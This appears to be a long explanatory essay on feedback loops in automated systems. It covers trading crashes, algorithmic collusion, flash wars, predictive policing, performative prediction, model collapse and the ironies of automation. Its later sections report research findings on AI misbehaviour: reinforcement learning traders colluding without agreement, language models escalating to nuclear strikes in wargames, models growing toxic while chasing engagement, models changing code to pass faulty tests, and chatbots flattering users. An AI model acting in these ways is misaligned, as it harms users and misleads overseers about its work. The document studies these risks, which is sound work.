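The regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), these ran to 151 pages and drew on data about 19 billion traded shares and the best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. The full findings took almost five months. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

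Nanex, a company that sells market data, disagreed with the official account. It blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in the New York Stock Exchange's data feed, which it thought had created a reinforcing loop. It also argued that the fund's program had never pushed the price down, because the program only offered contracts for sale and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen later examined the fund's orders and found that about half were market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available. Nanex was right that the fund sold most of its contracts, 40,000 of 75,000, after the low point, but the first 35,000 may still have done harm.

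Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues also changed their account of the high-frequency traders. An early version of their study (2010) concluded that these traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. The final version, accepted by a journal in 2016, emphasizes that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The relationship between price changes and their holdings stayed much the same as on the three previous days, while the relationship for slower market makers changed. Together, the high-frequency traders and market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000.

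The traders could have behaved as usual and still made the crash worse. A program that quickly sells any contracts it holds above a small limit does little harm if the buyer is a pension fund that will keep them. But if the buyer is another program with the same limit, the contracts are soon for sale again. The early and final versions are therefore less contradictory than they sound.

In 2015 the American authorities named a new suspect in the 2010 flash crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from west London. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade, so that others misjudge supply and demand. Fortune (2016) reports that on the day of the crash he placed about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, changed them thousands of times and then cancelled them. He pleaded guilty in November 2016, and in January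 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Even then, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

That caution seems right. According to the Department of Justice, Sarao admitted using his program from at least January 2009 until at least April 2014. If his orders had been enough to cause a crash by themselves, there should have been many more crashes in those five years. They may still have helped cause this one, when buyers were scarce and the fund was selling.

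Sometimes investigators never find a main cause. On 15 October 2014, prices in the market for US government debt swung violently within minutes, and the official investigation found no "clear, single cause", according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. Trading pauses can work even when the cause is unknown, and exchanges still rely on them. According to the broker Interactive Brokers, trading in share index futures paused several times on 9 April 2025, after an announcement that the United States was suspending tariffs. Preventing the next crash does require an explanation, because a poorly designed selling program, spoofing and a slow data feed each need a different remedy.

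### Knight Capital had 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, people at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had much more time to react and still failed. According to an SEC order of October 2013, the firm had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician had missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server started running the old code.

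Power Peg split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not tested Power Peg afterwards. The program therefore kept sending orders without counting the ones already filled. This error went further than that of the beer game players who ignored beer they had ordered, because those players did count the beer once it arrived.

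In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight Capital bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the losses began, engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers then ran Power Peg too. The engineers had the authority and time to intervene, but they misunderstood the fault.

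### Events shorter than a reaction

While analysing the 2010 crash, Nanex found many far smaller ones, which most traders had never heard of. It counted a mini flash crash whenever, within 1.5 seconds, a share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, up or down, and changed by more than 0.8%.

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues studied these events in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They found 18,520 of them between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day, according to the University of Miami's *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013). Even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice that they are in trouble. The number of events increased sharply as their duration fell below human reaction times. Johnson and colleagues took this as evidence of an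 abrupt change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

Johnson and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. A program that has to act within a millisecond must be simple, so it can use only a few strategies. Many programs may then use the same one at once and push the price in one direction. The researchers built a model that produces such crowding.

If an event is too fast for people, machines must have carried it out, but they were not necessarily reacting to one another. Many ordinary processes in an electronic market finish within a second. One large order, for example, can use up all the nearby offers in a few milliseconds without any other program reacting to it.

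*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes most mini flash crashes to American trading rules, which protect only the best price at each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer offering $100 for a share. The next buyers offer $99.99 on B, but only $99 and $98 on A. A seller who sends B an order just large enough to satisfy its $100 buyer may sell the rest on A, down to $98, even though B still has buyers at $99.99. Traders do this with "intermarket sweep orders", which execute immediately at the chosen exchange without searching elsewhere for a better price.

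Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four volatile months. Sweep orders accounted for about 68% of them, and the automatic routing of ordinary orders for another 5%. The researchers could not classify the rest. In one event, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs's share price fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and all but the first were sweep orders.

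This is good evidence that the rules matter, a point Johnson and colleagues had played down. But a label on an order does not identify the trader. If five programs reacted to one another and all used sweep orders, this classification would not distinguish them from one program selling everything. Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders, partly because ordinary investors can't send such orders.

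Their data also show that a person watching a screen could have learned little. In 38% of the events, traders had withdrawn the best displayed price before the public data feed could report the withdrawal. The disturbance also lasted much longer than the event. The average gap between the best buying and selling prices, a cost to anyone who trades, rose from 0.24% before an event to 0.58% in the minute after it.

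More recent evidence points to a shortage of orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded stocks in each year. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares. That was the week of a short squeeze, in which rising prices force people who had bet on a fall to buy. Most events in both years came soon after the market opened or after it closed, when few orders are waiting. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened beforehand, and the largest price jumps tended to involve little trading.

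Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a brief shortage of orders explains many events better than a chain reaction does, and that people could cause such a shortage as easily as machines could. But their data don't identify traders either, and a shortage may result from many programs cancelling their orders at the same time.

Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, did have data that identified high-frequency traders. They studied large price moves over ten seconds, which is slower than a mini flash crash. On average, these traders bought when others were selling heavily and sold when others were buying, which dampened the movement. But when several stocks moved sharply at once, they tended to trade with the movement. The same firms can therefore provide balancing feedback on most days and reinforcing feedback in a wider disturbance. Overall,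 Johnson and colleagues were right that much happens faster than people can react, but the evidence for a separate machine-only regime is weak.

### Trading programs that learn

In 2010, trading programs mostly followed rules that people had written. A program that learns its own strategy may do things its owner never considered, including cooperating with its competitors.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several traders have private information about an asset's value. When they trade heavily on that information, the price moves towards the true value and leaves them less profit. They would all earn more if each traded less, but any one of them could gain by trading more while the others did not. The traders were reinforcement learning programs, which try out actions and repeat those that earn more.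 They could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, yet they often learned to trade less and earned more than they would have under competition.

This happened in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned to punish one another for trading too heavily. If the price suggested that one had done so, the others traded heavily too for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. This worked only in markets calm enough for the programs to infer from the price what others were doing.

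The other way, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", requires no punishment. Suppose a program trades heavily and loses money through bad luck. It gives heavy trading a low score and stops doing it, so the score is never corrected. If it had been lucky instead, it would have kept trading heavily until the score became accurate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and heavy trading exposes a program to more of both. Programs with this flaw all come to trade too cautiously, even in noisy markets.

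A regulator would find it hard to stop such behaviour. Competition law usually depends on finding an agreement, and these programs have not made one. By reading each program's scores, a regulator might see that it avoids heavy trading, but not whether it does so to avoid punishment or because it learned badly. However, these algorithms are simple and trained for a very long time in a market whose rules never changed. Real competitors enter, leave and update their software, which could disrupt the cooperation before it becomes established.

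Language models behave differently because they have knowledge from training and can follow written instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) put them in a simulated stock market, where they consistently followed the strategies he gave them, even when this lost them money. The market produced sensible prices or bubbles, depending on the mix of strategies. He warns that models may respond to similar instructions in similar ways, so many firms using the same model could trade in the same direction.

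Some evidence also suggests that language models could make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the Federal Reserve, used language models to repeat classic experiments on herding, in which traders can either follow their own information or copy the crowd, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. The models copied the crowd less than people had, but they could be led to herd when they were instructed to maximize profit and herding was the profitable choice. Even traders who ignore each other may all sell at once if they use the same model to read the same news.

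That is also one of the main concerns of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), it warned that firms relying on the same few models or data sources could take similar positions and then react alike in a crisis. It also said a trading program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely, without any manager intending this. Both mechanisms are plausible, but most of the experimental evidence for them comes from simulations.

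### Could a war start this way?

Gizmodo reports that Johnson worried a machine-only phase could also emerge in cyber-attacks and cyber-warfare. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes a "flash war", in which autonomous systems on opposing sides react to each other and start or escalate a conflict before leaders understand what is happening.

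Suppose two navies face each other in a crisis, and each has drone ships that may fire if attacked. One drone misclassifies a fault or a warning shot as an attack and fires. The other side's drones return fire, as designed, and nearby systems on both sides treat the exchange as the beginning of a war. Each commander then sees real enemy attacks and has no quick way to learn that a mistake started them. Even commanders who want to stop must fear that the other side will keep firing.

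Scharre draws on the flash crash, but a similar event in war would be worse in some ways. An exchange can pause everyone's trading at once, but no authority can pause the fighting between two enemies. After the flash crash, the companies were still worth about as much as before and the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Shares change hands in microseconds, but ships and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, which gives people some time to intervene. The comparison is strongest for cyber operations and missile defence, where people may have only seconds to decide. It also assumes that both sides have let their systems respond with force without human approval, and that one response leads to another. If drones are allowed to shoot down incoming missiles but not to fire at whoever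 launched them, the loop may stop after one step.

Two simple rules can interact badly even when each is completely predictable. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon offering a book about flies for over a million dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27, and one eventually reached $23.7 million. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so either seller could easily have stopped the increase if anyone had been watching. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

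Militaries face a more serious version of the same difficulty because they keep their systems' rules secret from the opponents whose systems they may meet. Wong and colleagues (2020) at the RAND Corporation explored this in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, using a wargame in which experts played countries with widespread autonomous forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game with invented technology can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

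### Language models in wargames

Researchers can run a wargame many more times with language models than with human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and for no obvious reason. Nuclear attacks were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and safe.

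Newer models are much more capable, but this hasn't made them reliably cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. The models reasoned about deception and about what the opponent believed, so confusion alone doesn't explain their choices. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

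These results are hard to interpret without knowing what people would do. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the discussion. When a model simulated a discussion among several advisers, the advisers agreed far too readily. A leader who consulted such a group might take its agreement as a sign that the advice was sound.

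These experiments are limited as forecasts. The researchers chose the available actions and the rules for winning, and a model may treat a nuclear strike in a fictional game as a move with no victims. Human players in wargames don't face real consequences either. More importantly for a flash war, the games proceed in turns, so no player loses because the other side acted before they had time to think. The experiments test whether a model's judgement is dangerous, but the systems Scharre describes could escalate by following simple rules, without any judgement. The experiments are most relevant to leaders who might ask a model for advice in a crisis. They are good evidence that such advice can change with the model and the wording of the question.

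### Reasons to keep weapons predictable

A common reply to Scharre is that commanders don't want weapons they can't predict. A drone that fires at the wrong time can kill their own troops, reveal their position or start a war their government was trying to avoid. Horowitz (2019) argues in *When speed kills* that such fears can make militaries reluctant to give up control, even when more autonomy would be faster. In trading, by contrast, a firm can profit from speed while other people bear much of the cost of a crash.

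Official policy partly reflects this. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate without further instructions. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries have long operated defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and none of these systems has started a war.

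That record is reassuring about narrow defensive systems, but it is weaker evidence about large autonomous forces facing each other. The directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation and doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Even where approval is required, it may be too hasty to count as a judgement. A military that believes its enemy has removed people from decisions may feel it must do the same, although both would be safer if neither did.

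The book sellers show another limit of this reply. Each military can make its own weapons predictable to itself, but the risk of a flash war also depends on how those weapons respond to the enemy's. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, therefore suggest that rivals agree on how autonomous vehicles should behave when they meet, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their warships in 1972. Each side would need to reveal only enough about how its vehicles will act for the other to recognize a mistake, and could keep its software secret.

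## Systems that change the data they learn from

Traders noticed the flash crash within minutes. Other feedback loops take months or years, which leaves time to react, but people may never notice a problem because the records they would check come partly from the system itself. For example, a police department that wants to know whether its software sends patrols to the right places will look at its crime statistics, but many of the entries come from those same patrols.

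### Patrols and crime records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers can only discover crimes in the places they visit, and those crimes are added to the records that guide the next patrols.

Ensign and colleagues represent this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. Every day someone draws a ball, and the officer visits the district of that colour. The ball then goes back into the urn. If the officer has found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

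Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and an officer finds an incident on half of all visits to either. By chance, the record starts with six incidents in North and four in South. Software assigns visits based on these counts, so over the next 100 days the officer makes about 60 visits to North, finding 30 incidents, and 40 to South, finding 20. The record now has 36 incidents in North and 24 in South. The department has six times as much data, but North still accounts for 60% of recorded incidents, which wrongly suggests that it has more crime. Dividing incidents by visits would expose the mistake, but the software uses only the counts.

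Those figures are averages, and luck in the early weeks can shift the split either way. As records pile up, the split becomes harder to change. The long-run split follows a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With starting counts of six for North and four for South, North has about a one in six chance of getting more than three-quarters of the patrols in the long run, and South has a one in four chance of getting most of them.

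A small real difference makes the problem worse. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South, South's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. If each district starts with ten records and the software never deletes any, South would need roughly 20,000 records before it received twice as many patrols as North. Deleting old records speeds this up. In a simulation based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, each record had a 1% chance of being deleted every day. One of two neighbourhoods had 57% of the crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting practically all the patrols.

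To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police visit. In the example, North gets 60% of the visits, so the department drops 60% of the incidents found there and keeps 12 of the 30. It drops 40% of South's and keeps 12 of the 20. The record becomes 18 to 16 and keeps moving towards an even split. This discards about half of the data, but it only filters what goes into the software, so a department could use it without knowing how the software works. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used at the time. PredPol's predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run without the filter, but with it they centred on the right values, though they were still noisy.

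Calls from residents also dampen the loop, because they don't depend on where the officers are. If residents' reports count for half of the data, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of the patrols, which is tolerably close to the correct 57%. The danger depends a lot on the type of crime, because burglary victims usually call the police, but drug users don't report themselves.

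All this assumes that the crimes officers discover and residents report match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may not work if officers search people more aggressively in one district, or if residents of another don't trust the police enough to call. The evidence for the loop comes from mathematics and simulations, so it shows what such software can do but doesn't measure how far patrols in any real city have drifted.

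### When retraining settles down

Crime-prediction software mostly changes what people observe, but some predictions also change what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their payments enough to add half a point to the actual risk. The bank first predicts that 10% will default, but 15% do. It retrains its model and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. It then predicts 17.5%, and 18.75% default. The figures approach 20% and level off, because a prediction of 20% produces a default rate of 20%.

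Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining settles like this. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that result when people use that model. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable point if the loss is smooth, curves upwards everywhere, and satisfies

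ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data can move when the parameters change by a given amount. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change, so when β is large, a small shift in the data can change the slope a lot. γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. When γ is small, the loss may be nearly flat around its minimum, so a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way, while a large γ limits this movement.

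A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), states the result as a rate. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the bank this ratio is 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. As with the microphone and loudspeaker, the disturbance dies out if each pass multiplies it by less than one. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of actual risk, the predictions would keep climbing until the bank stopped lending.

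When the condition fails, the model's predictions may also swing back and forth forever as it is retrained. For example, a navigation app might predict a clear road, so everyone takes it and it jams. The app then retrains and predicts a jam, so everyone stays away and the road is clear. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind with no stable point.

A stable point can be bad for the people involved. The bank's final prediction is exactly right, so the model will look perfectly calibrated when checked against the data. But half of the defaults happen only because of the higher payments. Nobody can learn this from the bank's records without varying the interest rate or knowing what happened before the bank used the model.

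A stable point also may not have the lowest possible error. In another of the paper's examples, people's outcomes shift towards the model's forecast. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a forecast of 75% for one group, and the event then happens 75% of the time. If the model forecast 83% instead, the event would happen 77% of the time. That forecast would be slightly wrong, but its average squared error would be lower because it makes the outcome more predictable. The stable point and the lowest-error point are close together when ε is small. But a company that looked for the lowest error could end up rewarding its system for making people easier to predict, which few people would want from a recommender.

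The theorem doesn't cover most modern AI, because a neural network's loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity differently. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a result that needs no assumption about how the data respond, provided that the developer retrains repeatedly and then picks one of the resulting versions at random. This makes stability much easier to reach, but the stable point may still be a poor one.

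Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. But earlier deployments can have lasting effects on people, which matters for the evidence on what such systems do to them.

### Biases that pass between people and machines

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people to a machine and back to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 judgements chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

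The network amplified the bias because the judgements were noisy. If labels are random except that 53% are "sad", the best guess is always "sad", which is right 53% of the time. A network trained on such labels classified every group as sad. When the labels were accurate but had the same small bias, a network's bias stayed at 3 points.

Another 50 people, who had shown no overall bias beforehand, then judged 300 groups of faces, each time giving their own answer before they saw the network's. They chose "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials with the network and 61% in the last. Since they answered first, they weren't copying the network's answers and had evidently learned its bias.

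When people took the network's place, the bias didn't grow. This was partly because the other people's answers were less biased than the network's and partly because participants trusted them less. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed but only 11% when a person did. When the researchers presented a person's answers as coming from an AI, participants changed theirs 32% of the time.

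In a later experiment, people made estimates about moving dots. An algorithm that was always right made their estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. In another experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards.

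This is careful work, but it follows the loop only once. Nobody trained a second network on the newly biased judgements, so it is unclear whether the bias would have kept growing. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Some of the bias may correct itself, since most of the first group's bias came from the first quarter of the trials and faded with practice. A network trained on the judgements of experienced people might therefore have had little bias to amplify.

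### What recommendations do to opinions

Recommendation systems run a similar loop on billions of people. Every interaction gives an adaptive system new information, which affects what it shows next (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024, *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*). Critics fear that someone who clicks on an angry political video will be shown more of them, develop more extreme opinions, and then click on even more. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports this concern with a mathematical model and controlled experiments.

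Experiments closer to ordinary use have often found much less. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of them, some participants got three out of four recommendations from the same political side as the video they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the experiments can't rule out slower effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

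A large study during the 2020 American election replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on their political attitudes. Many people took this as good news about the algorithms, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an algorithm may affect people's politics even if switching it off doesn't. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people's politics. But switching it on, for people who had been using the chronological feed, moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's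 president.

The difference probably comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose posts stay in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. The same feed setting therefore shows different posts depending on the user's history, a possibility that Perdomo and colleagues excluded by assumption. An overseer who switches a system off to find out what it was doing may also see no change and wrongly conclude that it had no effect. Another possible explanation, which Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out, is that people who choose the chronological feed react differently from others. Only 24% of participants had been using it.

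Even this effect was limited, as the algorithm did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. Changing what the algorithm promotes may do slightly more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to re-rank, replace or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Across 9,386 people and five alternative algorithms, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This change is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily drive users away.

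All of these experiments compare individuals, which leaves out part of the loop. If politicians write angrier posts because an algorithm rewards anger, people with and without the algorithm will both read them, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly because writers would adapt. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that recommendations quickly radicalize large numbers of people, but we can learn much less from it about how they affect a society over ten years.

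### Models trained on other models' output

Language models learn from text on the web, and they now write some of that text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if this continued over generations of models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models made more errors and sometimes produced text that the first model would never have written. The researchers called this model collapse.

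When each model learns from the previous one's output, rare information disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't mention the disease. If that happens, no later model can learn about it from this data. Common information lasts much longer, so the models may still seem fine on an ordinary test.

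These results caused a lot of alarm, although the same paper had found that keeping 10% of the original data left only minor damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new text on the internet adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories and found that errors grew when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to all the earlier data. The larger amount of data doesn't explain this difference, because models still got worse when trained on equally large datasets of purely generated text.

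A simplified model shows why. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations the error is 100 times as large as after the first. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much as the first, so the total keeps growing but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error.

The experiments were a little less conclusive than the mathematics. In image models, errors still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "original" stories in the language experiment, so that test included no human writing.

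By 2025 researchers disagreed about whether accumulation prevents collapse or merely delays it, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes. They disagreed partly about what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025), a critical review of this research, counts eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) spells out several. One requires that the error grow without limit, which accumulation prevents in the simplified model. Another requires only that models no longer improve with more data as they would if that data were real. Accumulation may not prevent collapse in this second sense, since *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that too much generated text can leave the final model worse than one trained purely on real data.

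Work from 2026 focuses more on where information enters the loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic (model-generated) data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) seems to contradict this, because in its analysis a model trained entirely on another model's output can remain stable if that other model learns only from stable sources. The two claims are compatible if the first is about a closed loop, which receives no fresh information from outside.

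Checking answers can also supply outside information. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that training on generated data works well when the answers are verified, for example with correctness labels. This suggests that such training is fairly safe for programming and mathematics, where computers can check many of the answers. Essays and medical advice are harder to check. *SynthSentry* also points out that the existing remedies need a developer who controls the loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labels. Someone who downloads an unlabelled part of the web may meet none of these conditions.

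A sudden collapse of all future models therefore looks unlikely, and *Position* is right that the popular story oversimplified the evidence. A gradual loss of unusual facts and viewpoints is more plausible and would be harder to notice. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that using a variety of models reduces this kind of narrowing. That would help most if the models differ, which is doubtful when they learn from the same web pages.

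### Loops without retraining

A language model can also affect its own next input within minutes, while its parameters stay the same. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan and colleagues had a model rewrite social media posts to get more engagement, showing it how much engagement its earlier posts had received. As the model built on what had worked, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity. A safety test of the model's first post would have missed the rise in toxicity.

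The feedback can also be wrong. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks with some incorrect test cases. The models could edit only their programs, not the tests, so the right response was to leave a correct program unchanged when it failed a bad test. Even the latest models of early 2026 often changed their code to satisfy the test. A programmer who saw only that all the tests passed would think the code had improved. Training on deliberately faulty feedback reduced some of this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

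In a conversation, the feedback comes from the user. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that leading chatbots commonly flatter users or agree with them too readily. Such replies made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but people trusted and preferred the chatbots that gave them. If developers train the next model on users' preferences, it will probably flatter them more. Approvals from tired overseers could have a similar effect.

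Suppose someone tells a chatbot their side of a quarrel with a friend, and the chatbot agrees that the friend behaved badly. The user's next message is likely to be more one-sided, and the chatbot has only the user's account to go on. After ten exchanges, the user may feel that an impartial adviser has examined the case and confirmed their view, even though they supplied all the evidence.

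## How supervising automation weakens the supervisor

People who supervise machines can lose practice at the work the machines do for them. Over time, they may get worse at noticing when a machine is wrong, and they may then rely on it even more. This slow reinforcing loop leaves them less able to manage the fast feedback loops they are supposed to correct.

### Bainbridge's argument

By the early 1980s, computers did much of the routine work in process plants and cockpits, and operators stayed mainly to handle emergencies. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that these operators lose the abilities they need to do so.

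She argues that a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever was too hard to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, which mostly happens in unusual situations.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Without practice, people lose their feel for gain and timing, so even a formerly skilled operator may make the process swing. This makes it hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's corrections are causing the swings.

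Operators also need knowledge, which people recall most easily when they use it often. To decide quickly, they need an up-to-date picture of the process as well. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over after an alarm has no time to prepare this way.

The automatic system can make this worse by hiding the fault. Suppose a tank has a slow leak, and an automatic valve keeps the level constant by letting in more water. As the leak grows, the valve opens from 50% to 70% to 90%, while the level on the operator's screen stays the same. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open, which leaves the operator no room to correct it.

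Supervisors can't realistically solve this by watching more closely. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because if a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules.

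The most successful systems may need the most operator training, because a plant that fails once in ten years doesn't give its operators the practice that frequent alarms would. Bainbridge also saw that many supervisors of her day had once run their plants by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills.

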